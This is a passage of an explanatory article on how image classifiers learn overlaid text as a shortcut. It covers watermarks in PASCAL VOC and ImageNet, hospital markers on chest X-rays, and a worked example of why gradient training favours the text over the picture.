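# Overlaid text as a shortcut in image classifiers, and the gap it opens between validation and test accuracy

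## What it means for a classifier to learn the text instead of the picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". It learns from a collection of pictures that people have labelled. Many such collections contain overlaid text, which is writing that someone added to a picture afterwards, such as a caption, a watermark, the name of a photo agency, or the marker on a radiograph. If the text tends to appear with one label, the classifier can learn the text and ignore what the picture shows. It will then do very well on pictures from the same collection and badly on pictures where the text is missing or appears with a different label.

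Suppose every smiling face in a smile classifier's training set has the word HAPPY written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. The HappyFaces benchmark consists of images like these. After training, the classifier sorts such photographs almost without error, but it could have learned either the expressions or the words, since both fit the training photographs equally well. Given a smiling face marked SAD, a classifier that learned about mouths and eyes will label it "smiling", while one that learned about lettering will label it "not smiling". An ordinary neural network may well do the latter, because large letters stand out more than the curve of a mouth.

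### Training, validation and test images

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass those numbers through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each label, then predict the label with the highest score. The arithmetic contains adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a loss function turns the mismatch between the network's scores and the correct labels into a single penalty, and an optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This repeats over many batches of images. Training uses only the images and their labels, and as Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a label such as "waterbird" doesn't explain what makes a bird a waterbird. The network can therefore learn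 any pattern that lowers the penalty.

A large enough network can lower the penalty by memorising its training images, so developers hold some images back. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the model or decide when to stop training, and save a test set for the end to estimate how the finished classifier will do on new pictures. Usually they shuffle one collection and split it into training, validation and test sets, so all three share its quirks. A validation or test set is matched if it comes from the same collection as the training images and so has the same link between text and label.

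The intended cue is the pictured content that the label describes, which in the smile example is the facial expression. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, and that the classifier's makers did not want it to use. In an agreeing image, the text points to the correct label (HAPPY on a smile), and in a conflict image, it points to a wrong one (SAD on a smile). The share of conflict images in a dataset is its mix rate, *m*. The smile collection has *m* = 0, which is called complete correlation.

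Steinmann and colleagues define this more formally. *F*<sub>relevant</sub> is the set of input features that the intended solution uses, and *c*(*f<sub>i</sub>*, *f<sub>j</sub>*) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly an input feature *f<sub>i</sub>* correlates with a target feature *f<sub>j</sub>*. The correlation is spurious whenever *f<sub>i</sub>* lies outside *F*<sub>relevant</sub>, even if *c* = 1, as it can be for HAPPY and smiling. On their account, a shortcut appears only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given classifier never learns, and inspecting the dataset won't show whether the classifier learned it.

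A distribution shift is a change between training and use in how often combinations of features occur. In a shifted test set, the link between text and label is weaker than in training, absent, or reversed. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) builds one unshifted and one shifted test set, using 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experimenters stamped a watermark on every 6 in the training images. The unshifted test set kept that arrangement. In the shifted one, they stamped the watermark on 20% of images across all ten digits, so it no longer helped identify a 6.

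A text shortcut can still work under other shifts. If the new photographs are darker but every photograph of a smile still has HAPPY written on it, a classifier that relies on the word will still work, possibly better than one that relies on faces. A test has to change the text to show whether a classifier relies on it.

### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training images. A matched validation set exposes this, but it doesn't expose a classifier's reliance on overlaid text. An overfitted smile classifier might have memorised that the photograph with the green lampshade is a smiling one. New photographs don't contain the lampshade, so its validation accuracy drops and the developer notices. A classifier that relies on the words HAPPY and SAD still scores well on new photographs from the same collection, because they have those words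 on them too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the images they work on. Only some of all possible rules get the training images right. Of these, overfit rules fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts work on those new images but fail on images from a systematically different source. The intended solution works on all three sets. A developer who has images only from the original source cannot tell it from a shortcut.

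*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes models trained to distinguish horses from zebras using different proportions of watermarked images. When about 25% of the images were watermarked, accuracy with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6%. With more watermarking the difference grew to 50%, at which point the model labeled every watermarked image "zebra" and every other image "horse". It scored perfectly on the watermarked test set but got only half of the clean images right, because it labeled them all "horse". An overfitted model would also have been less accurate on new watermarked images.

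The usual remedy for overfitting is more data, but here it can fail completely. A thousand more smiling faces will break the coincidental link with the lampshade, but if all of them carry the word HAPPY, they will only strengthen the link between the word and the label. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that scaling up a dataset does not by itself remove the opportunities for shortcuts. Once the text changes, the drop in accuracy depends on the mix rate of the new images.

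### Four things a classifier can pick up from text

"The classifier learned the text" can mean several things, and they fail under different conditions. It may have learned that text is present at all, which is all the zebra model needed. It may have learned where the text sits. It may go by what the text looks like, meaning its font, size, colour and letter shapes. Or it may respond to what the words say. (Position, size, font and colour together make up the text layout.)

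In the smile collection, a classifier could sort the photographs by the appearance of the text alone. HAPPY has five letters and SAD has three, so it could use the width of the lettering without being able to tell an H from an S. The presence of text wouldn't help, because every photograph has a word on it, and neither would its position if both words are in the same spot.

We can separate the four using a hypothetical collection in which they all occur together: smiling faces carry HAPPY in white capitals at the top left, and unsmiling faces carry no text. We take an unsmiling face that the trained classifier labels correctly and add HAPPY exactly as it appears on the smiling faces. If the label doesn't change to "smiling", we have no sign that the classifier relies on the text in that image. If it does change, we replace the word with each of the following in turn.

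| Text on the unsmiling face | Classifier relies on presence | Relies on position | Relies on appearance | Relies on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABLE, new corner, new lettering | smiling | not smiling | not smiling | not smiling |
| TABLE, top left, new lettering | smiling | smiling | not smiling | not smiling |
| YPHAP, new corner, white capitals | smiling | not smiling | smiling | not smiling |
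| GLAD, new corner, new lettering | smiling | not smiling | not smiling | smiling |

Each column has its own pattern. Real classifiers will give less clear results, so a sensible test uses many faces and compares how often the answer changes. If the original HAPPY changes the answer but none of the four replacements does, the classifier probably depends on a combination, such as those letters in that corner.

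Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a network learning position, which sounds like the least plausible of the four. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they controlled for location. The network had used location even though it could have learned the shapes. It was fully connected, meaning that every pixel has its own weights. In a footnote to their review, they say that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would prevent it from taking this shortcut. Elsewhere in the review, they say more cautiously that convolutions make location harder to use.

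The word GLAD never appears in the smile photographs, so a classifier trained from scratch on them cannot learn that GLAD means nearly the same as HAPPY. If anything, GLAD looks more like SAD, because both are short and end in the same two letters. Only a model with knowledge from earlier training could be expected to fill in the last column of the table.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, is the standard example of such a model. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) wrote 150 words in red across the middle of 274 pictures and counted how often CLIP's label changed. The label changed 92.77% of the time when the words and labels were both broad categories, and 73.97% of the time when both were specific. In both conditions, the written word was one of the available labels. When it wasn't, the label still changed 41.24% of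 the time for broad words with specific labels, and 28.29% of the time for specific words with broad labels.

Those last two figures are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of a word's meaning. Some of the new labels were related to the written word, which looks like reading. Others may have changed because a red word was covering the middle of the picture. Nonsense words are the natural control, since they cover the picture but have no meaning. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska et al., 2022) uses the term "text string" for both real English words and random letters.

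Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, use a stricter control. They put each word on 96 background photographs, in varying fonts and positions, and made a twin of every image in which a scrambled texture fills the same box in the same colour. Subtracting the model's internal representation of the twin removes most of the effect of something merely being there. They then average over the backgrounds and subtract the mean over the vocabulary, which leaves a direction for each word, and look at which other words lie close to it.

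DINOv2-G, an older model that learned from images without captions or labels, appears to group words by how they look. Its nearest neighbour for "germany" is "meatloaf", and its nearest neighbour for "petrol" is "patrol". For DINOv3-H, a newer model that also learned from images alone, the nearest neighbour of "germany" is "berlin", and the right capital is among the ten nearest words for 60% of the country–capital pairs. So captions are not strictly necessary for learning word meaning, at least in the largest models. Appearance still matters even in the larger DINOv3-7B, which places "petrol" slightly closer to "patrol" than to "gasoline". These are measurements of representations, and a smile classifier built on DINOv3 might use either the meaning of HAPPY or the width of the word.

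### When the text is a fair cue

Text can be a legitimate cue. A road-sign classifier should use the letters on a stop sign, which are part of the photographed object. Materzyńska and colleagues distinguish such "image text in the wild" from text rendered onto a finished photograph. But overlaid text can be legitimate too. If the task is to separate memes from plain photographs, and a meme is a captioned image, then the classifier should use the caption.

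Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and can't be determined from the pixels alone. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of water in the background of bird photographs, which is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their characteristics but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. Similarly, someone could use the photographs in the smile collection to train a program to tell the word HAPPY from the word SAD, and then the smile would be the shortcut.

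A cue can be a real feature of an object and still not be enough to identify it. A stop-sign classifier that responds only to the word "STOP" will presumably mistake a T-shirt printed with the word for a stop sign, and miss stop signs in other languages. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem with texture, which is a real feature of a cat or an elephant, but networks tend to rely on it alone.

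### Clever Hans and the name "shortcut learning"

The idea is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's performance in *Clever Hans* (1911 in English). Hans got 90 to 100% of answers right when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner didn't. As the taps reached the correct number, questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and the horse stopped.

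In Pfungst's early tests, the blinders were small enough that Hans could sometimes see round them. The horse got 24% right when he definitely couldn't see the questioner and 72% right in the many trials where it was doubtful. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53% and makes it look as if Hans could manage without the cue. With larger blinders, Hans scored 89% when he saw the questioner and 6% when he didn't. A test that only partly removes a cue, whether a head movement or a caption, can make a subject that depends on it entirely appear not to need it.

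Machine learning researchers use "Clever Hans" as a name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. Researchers had also worked on related problems under other headings, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning and the "tank legend". In a 2020 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geirhos and colleagues gathered these under "shortcut learning" and gave the term the definition that later work builds on. Four years later, Steinmann and colleagues still found separate lines of research on shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders, often about the same thing. They recommend keeping "confounder" for its causal sense, a common cause of two things that occur together, and using "shortcut" for the rest.

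## How text becomes tied to a label in real datasets

The words on the HappyFaces photographs are there on purpose, but in most datasets nobody planned the link between text and label. The text was already on the pictures when somebody collected them, and it correlates with a label because of where the pictures came from.

People often build an image dataset one class at a time. They search the web for horses and then for cardboard boxes, or they collect X-rays of sick patients from one hospital and X-rays of healthy people from an existing archive. Pictures of different classes therefore tend to come from different websites, photographers, hospitals or machines, many of which add text to every image they produce. A photo agency stamps its name, a factory adds its contact details, and a camera prints the date.

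We can write this down. Let *y* be the label, *s* the source of a picture, and *t* the presence of a particular piece of text. If the text depends only on the source, then

*P*(*t* | *y*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*t* | *s*) *P*(*s* | *y*).

The left side is the share of a class's pictures that carry the text. To calculate it, we multiply the rate at which each source adds the text by the share of the class that the source supplied, then sum over the sources.

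For text to become tied to a label, the sources of the images must differ in the text they add, and the classes must draw on those sources in different proportions. Suppose an agency stamps all its photographs and a second source stamps none. If the agency supplied 90% of the smiling faces and 10% of the unsmiling ones, a classifier could get 90% of a balanced collection right by looking only for the stamp. The stamp would be useless as a cue if the agency had supplied half of each class, or if both sources put the same stamp on all their photographs.

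Describing the link between text and label takes both *P*(*t* | *y*), the share of pictures in the class that have the text, and *P*(*y* | *t*), the share of pictures with the text that belong to the class. If a stamp appears on one horse picture in five and on no other pictures, *P*(*t* | *y*) = 0.2 but *P*(*y* | *t*) = 1, so the stamp always identifies a horse picture even though most horse pictures lack it.

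### The source tag on the horses in PASCAL VOC

Something similar happened with PASCAL VOC 2007, an image classification benchmark with 9,963 photographs and 20 classes, such as person, car and horse. Its organisers gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed this for years.

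Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, came across the tag while comparing two kinds of classifier. The older kind, a Fisher vector classifier, measures edges and gradients in small patches across the picture, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a simple linear classifier. It makes one summary for the whole picture and one for each of seven regions, so a pattern that recurs in the lower left is recorded in a separate set of numbers. The newer kind was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

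The Fisher vector classifier and the network did about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures of the class above all the others. Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier was well behind, at 59.99% against 72.12%, and on sheep it was behind by almost 25 points. In hindsight its score on horses looks suspiciously good, but nobody could have inferred a tag from the scores alone, because the two methods were also nearly level on chairs and sofas.

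Bach and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. The pixels relevant to the network were on the horse, while nearly all the relevance for the Fisher vector classifier was in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a copyright tag.

Four years later, much the same group (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about 20% of the horse pictures had similar tags at the bottom or bottom left. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly rejected as a horse, that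 classifier detected a horse.

These edits show that the tag can decide a prediction, but not how often it does. Four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that the model relies "mainly" on it can't be right for the class as a whole. A classifier that recognised only the tag could put a fifth of the horses at the top of its ranking and would have to order the rest at random. Its average precision would be little more than 20%, far below the model's 80.45%.

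The classifier must have used other cues as well, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found some of them with SpRAy, a method that sorts heatmaps into groups automatically. Two groups centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Another group centred on a horse with its rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other equipment from riding events, so even without the tag, the classifier was partly recognising horse shows.

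Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network ignored the tag mostly because of its earlier training on ImageNet. ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), so the network already had features for horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the network on the 2012 edition, whose horse pictures may have carried the tag less often. The two also differed in design and input resolution.

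Later experiments suggest that deep networks learn this shortcut too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep model trained to treat PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures. The model's heatmaps highlighted the watermark, along with bars, grids and fences. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses networks whose parameters are probability distributions, so each prediction has many possible heatmaps. The watermark contributed strongly to the label "horse" in 95% of the sampled heatmaps.

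### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

One of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet, is "carton", meaning a cardboard box. Many of the carton pictures in its training set have Chinese writing across the middle. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that the writing gives the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. They conjecture that the association between cartons and such writing already existed on the web, which makes sense, since sellers have the most reason to publish photographs of plain cardboard boxes.

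Anders and colleagues had already searched ImageNet for such artefacts in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), and later papers credit them with linking the watermark to cartons, although Li and colleagues present this as a new discovery. Many carton pictures also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) explains that networks probably don't use this text because the usual preparation of ImageNet pictures crops away the corners.

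None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so for this class the validation set does not match the training set. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gets 48% of cartons right, compared with about 76% of all pictures. This gap is a hint of the problem, but it is easy to miss among 1,000 classes because even a perfect score on cartons would have raised overall accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

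To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-Watermark, or ImageNet-W. They laid a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, over the centre of every picture in the validation set and left the labels unchanged. If we treat the watermark as a cue for "carton", every picture except the cartons is a conflict image, so the mix rate is 0.999.

They use two measures:

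- **IN-W Gap** is accuracy on ImageNet-W minus accuracy on the ordinary validation set, over all 1,000 classes. A large negative number means that the watermark does a lot of damage.
- **Carton Gap** is the same difference for the carton class only. It is positive if the watermark helps the classifier find cartons.

A watermark that makes cartons easier to recognise is better evidence of a shortcut than one that lowers accuracy. Writing across the middle of a picture hides part of the object, so it could lower the accuracy of a classifier that had never seen a watermarked carton. It's much harder to see why it would make a carton easier to recognise, unless the classifier had learned to associate the writing with cartons.

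ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, a drop of 26.7 points. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, from 24 to 44 correct out of the 50 carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Across all the models that Li and colleagues compared, the IN-W Gap averaged −10.7 points and the Carton Gap averaged +26.7, which matches the size of ResNet-50's drop only by coincidence.

The table gives some of their results, followed by two from *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026). ViT and DeiT models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to combine.

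| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet-32gf (SEER) | a billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captioned web images | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
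| ViT-S/16 (2026) | ImageNet | 78.9 | −10.0 | +28.7 |
| DeiT-S (2026) | ImageNet | 79.9 | −8.25 | +28.7 |

The two measures don't move together. The MAE model loses only 3.5 points overall, but its Carton Gap is +30. It has clearly learned to associate the watermark with cartons, though its evidence about most other objects is strong enough to outweigh the watermark.

More varied training data seems to reduce the Carton Gap. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, models trained only on ImageNet or altered versions of it have gaps of 22 to 52 points, while models first trained on larger collections have gaps of 8 to 24. None of the models has a gap of zero, not even the CLIP models, which classified the pictures without any training on ImageNet's labels. To explain this, Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train some CLIP models. They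 found watermarked cartons there too, and a larger crawl of the web will include more images from carton sellers.

#### Is the drop really about cartons?

The carton shortcut explains only part of the accuracy that models lose when a watermark is added. Li and colleagues also report the average probability that each model assigns to "carton". When they added the watermark, this probability rose by 7.56 percentage points for ResNet-50, while accuracy fell by 26.7. If the average probability is a fair guide to how many pictures get that label, then pictures mislabelled as cartons explain less than a third of the lost accuracy. For the CLIP model in the table, the probability of "carton" rose by 0.01 points and accuracy fell by 4.4, so they explain almost none of the loss. The well-known figure of 10.7 points therefore measures the total damage from the watermark and overstates the effect of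 the carton shortcut.

Some of the remaining damage probably comes from other classes with the same problem. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) took 998 pictures from ImageNet and made four watermarked copies of each, with seven random characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or seven random digits at a random place in the picture. They then measured how well each of a network's 1,000 output scores separated watermarked pictures from clean ones.

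They measured sensitivity with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An output unaffected by the watermark has an AUC of about 0.5, and one that always rises in response to it has an AUC of 1. They tested 20 well-known networks, and nearly all had outputs that were sensitive to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. A few outputs consistently fell when Chinese characters were present.

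An output can react to a watermark without changing the predicted label, so the watermark may not be able to trigger all 285 classes whose outputs are sensitive to it. For example, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes switching off the 20 most relevant filters that respond to the watermark in a VGG-16 network. These filters had helped the network recognise safes, but it could still do so without them. The same filters also served several other classes.

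The networks seem to have learned the look of Chinese lettering, not particular words. Li and colleagues found that the shortcut works even when the characters differ from those in the training pictures, and they conclude that the watermark's presence matters, rather than its content. But Bykov and colleagues found much weaker responses to other scripts, including Latin, which suggests that the script matters too. The outputs that did respond to other scripts belonged to classes like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a fair cue. The characters were in random places, so the networks don't need them to be in a particular position.

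#### Results from 2026

The carton shortcut persists in newer models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet, and the standard version had an IN-W Gap of −10.0 and a Carton Gap of +28.7, close to the averages that Li and colleagues reported for much older models. We should expect this, since the training pictures are the same. We can infer little from it about the largest models of 2026, which learn from far more than ImageNet.

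Van der Wal and colleagues tested a change to how transformers weigh patches, hoping to keep the network's attention on the object. With the change, the small ViT's Carton Gap fell from 28.7 to 27.0, averaged over three training runs. Each of the 50 carton pictures is worth 2 points, so the improvement is less than one picture, and the results varied by more than that between runs. DeiT-S improved more, from 28.7 to 23.0, or nearly three pictures.

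*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the idea to models that may be able to read. It uses ten ImageNet classes and replaces the Chinese watermark with English words such as "church". It then keeps only the image-word pairs that reduce accuracy the most, so its results aren't comparable with those above. The paper suggests that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, doesn't learn to attend to written hints the way CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, do.

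### Markers on chest radiographs

On a chest X-ray, an L or an R shows which side of the body is which, and other markings may record the hospital, the patient's position, or the use of a portable machine at the bedside. Some markers are metal tokens placed next to the patient during the exposure, so they are part of the original image, but this makes no difference to a classifier that receives a grid of pixels.

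Hospitals differ both in the markers they use and in how many of their patients are ill, so the markings can be tied to a disease even though none of them names one. Within one hospital, staff tend to use the portable machine for patients who can't easily get to the X-ray department, and those patients are often sicker. The formula at the start of this section is too simple for that case, because the text depends on the patient as well as the source.

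In the standard study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American institutions and trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's network 3,807. The share of images with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

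With differences that large, a classifier can do well by recognising the hospital. Consider a program that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, without looking at the lungs. From the figures above, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the two collections come from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia do. For a score with just two values, the AUC is

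½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this trivial rule on their combined test set. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the held-out images from the NIH and from Mount Sinai.

A pneumonia detector trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The Indiana collection contains only about 40 cases of pneumonia, so the second figure is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885), but the drop is statistically significant. Results were significantly worse on external than internal images in three of the study's five such comparisons.

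In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the NIH and Mount Sinai images so that the two sites differed only in their rate of pneumonia. When the rates were equal, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on internal images. When one site had ten times the rate of the other, its score on internal images rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the detector used the hospital as a cue, because the lungs were no easier to read than before.

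The pneumonia study is weaker evidence about text. A network might recognise a hospital from its markers, but also from the brightness of its images, the model of its scanner or the way patients stand. Geirhos and colleagues give a hospital-specific metal token as an example of what the pneumonia network detected, and Bykov and colleagues cite the study as a case of reliance on patient information in the image. Still, moving from New York to Indiana changes many things about the images at once, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show how much of the problem was due to markers. Erasing a tag from a horse picture does isolate the tag's effect.

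Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which models for diagnosing COVID from radiographs performed significantly worse once cues such as hospital tags were removed. Early COVID datasets were especially prone to linking such cues to the diagnosis, because researchers often had to take positive images from new public repositories and negative ones from older hospital archives. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any marker that is standard at only one source correlates perfectly with the label.

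### How much text, and how closely it follows the label

The horse tag appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so *P*(*t* | *y*) is about 0.2. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe such tags as distinctive of that class, so *P*(*y* | *t*) is presumably close to 1. Erasing every tag could affect at most a fifth of the horse pictures, however heavily the classifier relied on the tags.

It is harder to tell how closely the carton watermark is tied to its label, because Li and colleagues say only that "many" of the training cartons have it. It is less exclusive to its class than the horse tag, since other ImageNet classes contain Chinese watermarks too. Watermarked pictures are probably uncommon in ImageNet overall. Bykov and colleagues started with 1,000 sample pictures and discarded only two for already having Chinese writing on them. That is a crude estimate, but it suggests that a small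 number of marked pictures in a collection of over a million is enough to create the shortcut if they are concentrated in a few classes.

Radiographs are at the opposite extreme from the horses. Nearly all of them carry some marking, but the marking is a poor guide to any one patient's diagnosis. *P*(*y* | *t*) for a Mount Sinai marker is only 0.34, the lowest of the three cues, since about two-thirds of the hospital's images showed no pneumonia. The marker is still very useful to a classifier because the corresponding figure for the NIH is 0.012, so the marker changes the odds of pneumonia on nearly every image. Nearly every prediction is therefore at risk when the detector moves to a new hospital.

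How common the text is also affects how easily anyone will notice the shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* reports an experiment with horses and zebras that ranked a planted watermark against other parts of the picture by contribution to predictions. With a quarter of the images watermarked, accuracy barely depended on the watermark, but its average rank among the 12 image segments was already about 2.3. Marking more images improved the rank only to about 1.5. The experiment used two classes and an artificial mark, so the exact threshold won't carry over to PASCAL VOC. But the horse tag, on a fifth of the pictures, could plausibly have had a large influence on the classifier while making little difference to its accuracy.

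## Why training favours the text over the picture

In the smile collection, the faces match the labels as well as the overlaid words do, so a network could fit its training images using either. Training usually favours the words because it changes the parameters most where the input varies strongly and consistently with the label, and overlaid text usually varies this way more than a face does.

The first step of training shows this in a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by its own weight and answers "smiling" if the total is positive. If all the weights start at zero and half the faces are smiling, the first step changes the weights in proportion to the average smiling photograph minus the average unsmiling one. If HAPPY is always in white capitals at the top left of the smiling photographs, it stays sharp in the average. The smiles mostly blur, because people turn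 their heads, stand nearer or further away, and catch the light from different sides. A pixel that falls on a lip in one photograph falls on a cheek or a wall in another.

Overlaid text also has the advantage of high contrast and sharp edges. A white letter over dark hair changes a pixel from nearly black to white, while a smile changes the shading of a cheek much less. Many of the first filters in a convolutional network respond to abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and lettering contains many of these.

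If the text changes position between pictures, it blurs in the average too, and the classifier with one weight per pixel gets little from it. A convolutional network can still find the text because the letters keep their shape. Faint or tiny text has less of an advantage in any network.

### A worked example with two features

We can follow the whole of training if we reduce each photograph to two numbers, a text feature and a picture feature. Let the label *y* be +1 for a smiling face and −1 for an unsmiling one. The text feature is *ay* and the picture feature is *by*, where the positive constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly each feature varies with the label. Either feature alone predicts every training label, so the correlation is complete.

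Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

*f* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*ay* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*by*.

The sign of *f* is the predicted label. Multiplying *f* by *y* gives the score in favour of the correct label, *M* = *aw*<sub>1</sub> + *bw*<sub>2</sub>, which is the same for every training image because *y*² = 1. The loss is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*M*</sup>), and each step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* makes these changes:

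*w*<sub>1</sub> increases by *ηa*σ(−*M*), and *w*<sub>2</sub> increases by *ηb*σ(−*M*).

Here σ(−*M*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*M*</sup>), the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. Both changes contain this factor, so if the weights start from zero, the ratio of the weights is *a*:*b* after every step. Their contributions to the output are *aw*<sub>1</sub> and *bw*<sub>2</sub>, which are in the ratio *a*²:*b*². The ratio is squared because a larger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number.

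With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the ratio is 9:1, so the text supplies nine tenths of the output. In a conflict image the text feature changes sign, and the score in favour of the correct label becomes −0.9*M* + 0.1*M* = −0.8*M*. Because this score is negative, the classifier gets every conflict image wrong. The same happens whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

The example also shows the gradient shrinking. If the steps are very small, *M* + *e*<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 = (*a*² + *b*²)*t*, where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. The last column of the table gives the picture's contribution after the same amount of training on images with no text.

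| Training time *t* | σ(−*M*) | Text's contribution | Picture's contribution | Picture's contribution without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 2.2 | 0.047 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 15.2 | 0.0067 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2,204 | 0.000045 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

By *t* = 15.2, the picture's weight is changing about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The classifier has learned little about the picture, but the text has already made the loss small, and only the loss drives changes to the weight. At this point, the classifier gives about 98% probability to the wrong label on a conflict image. Doubling the picture's contribution from 0.5 to 1.0 then takes more than a hundred times as long as all the training before it.

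Removing the text does less harm than reversing it. At *t* = 15.2, an image without text still has a score of 0.5 in favour of the correct label, so the classifier gets it right with 62% confidence. Real pictures are noisier than this, and the noise would often outweigh a contribution that small.

A second layer makes the imbalance worse. In a minimal version, each weight is the product of two numbers, and all four numbers start at 0.1. The gradient for each number is then multiplied by the other number in its pair, so whichever pair is ahead grows faster and its lead compounds. By the time *M* reaches 5, the text supplies about 99% of the output, compared with 90% for a single layer.

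### Simplicity bias

In the example, training favours the text because its numbers are larger. Training can also favour the text because the rule for using it is simpler. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and researchers had often cited it as a reason neural networks do well on new images. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examined the harm it can do.

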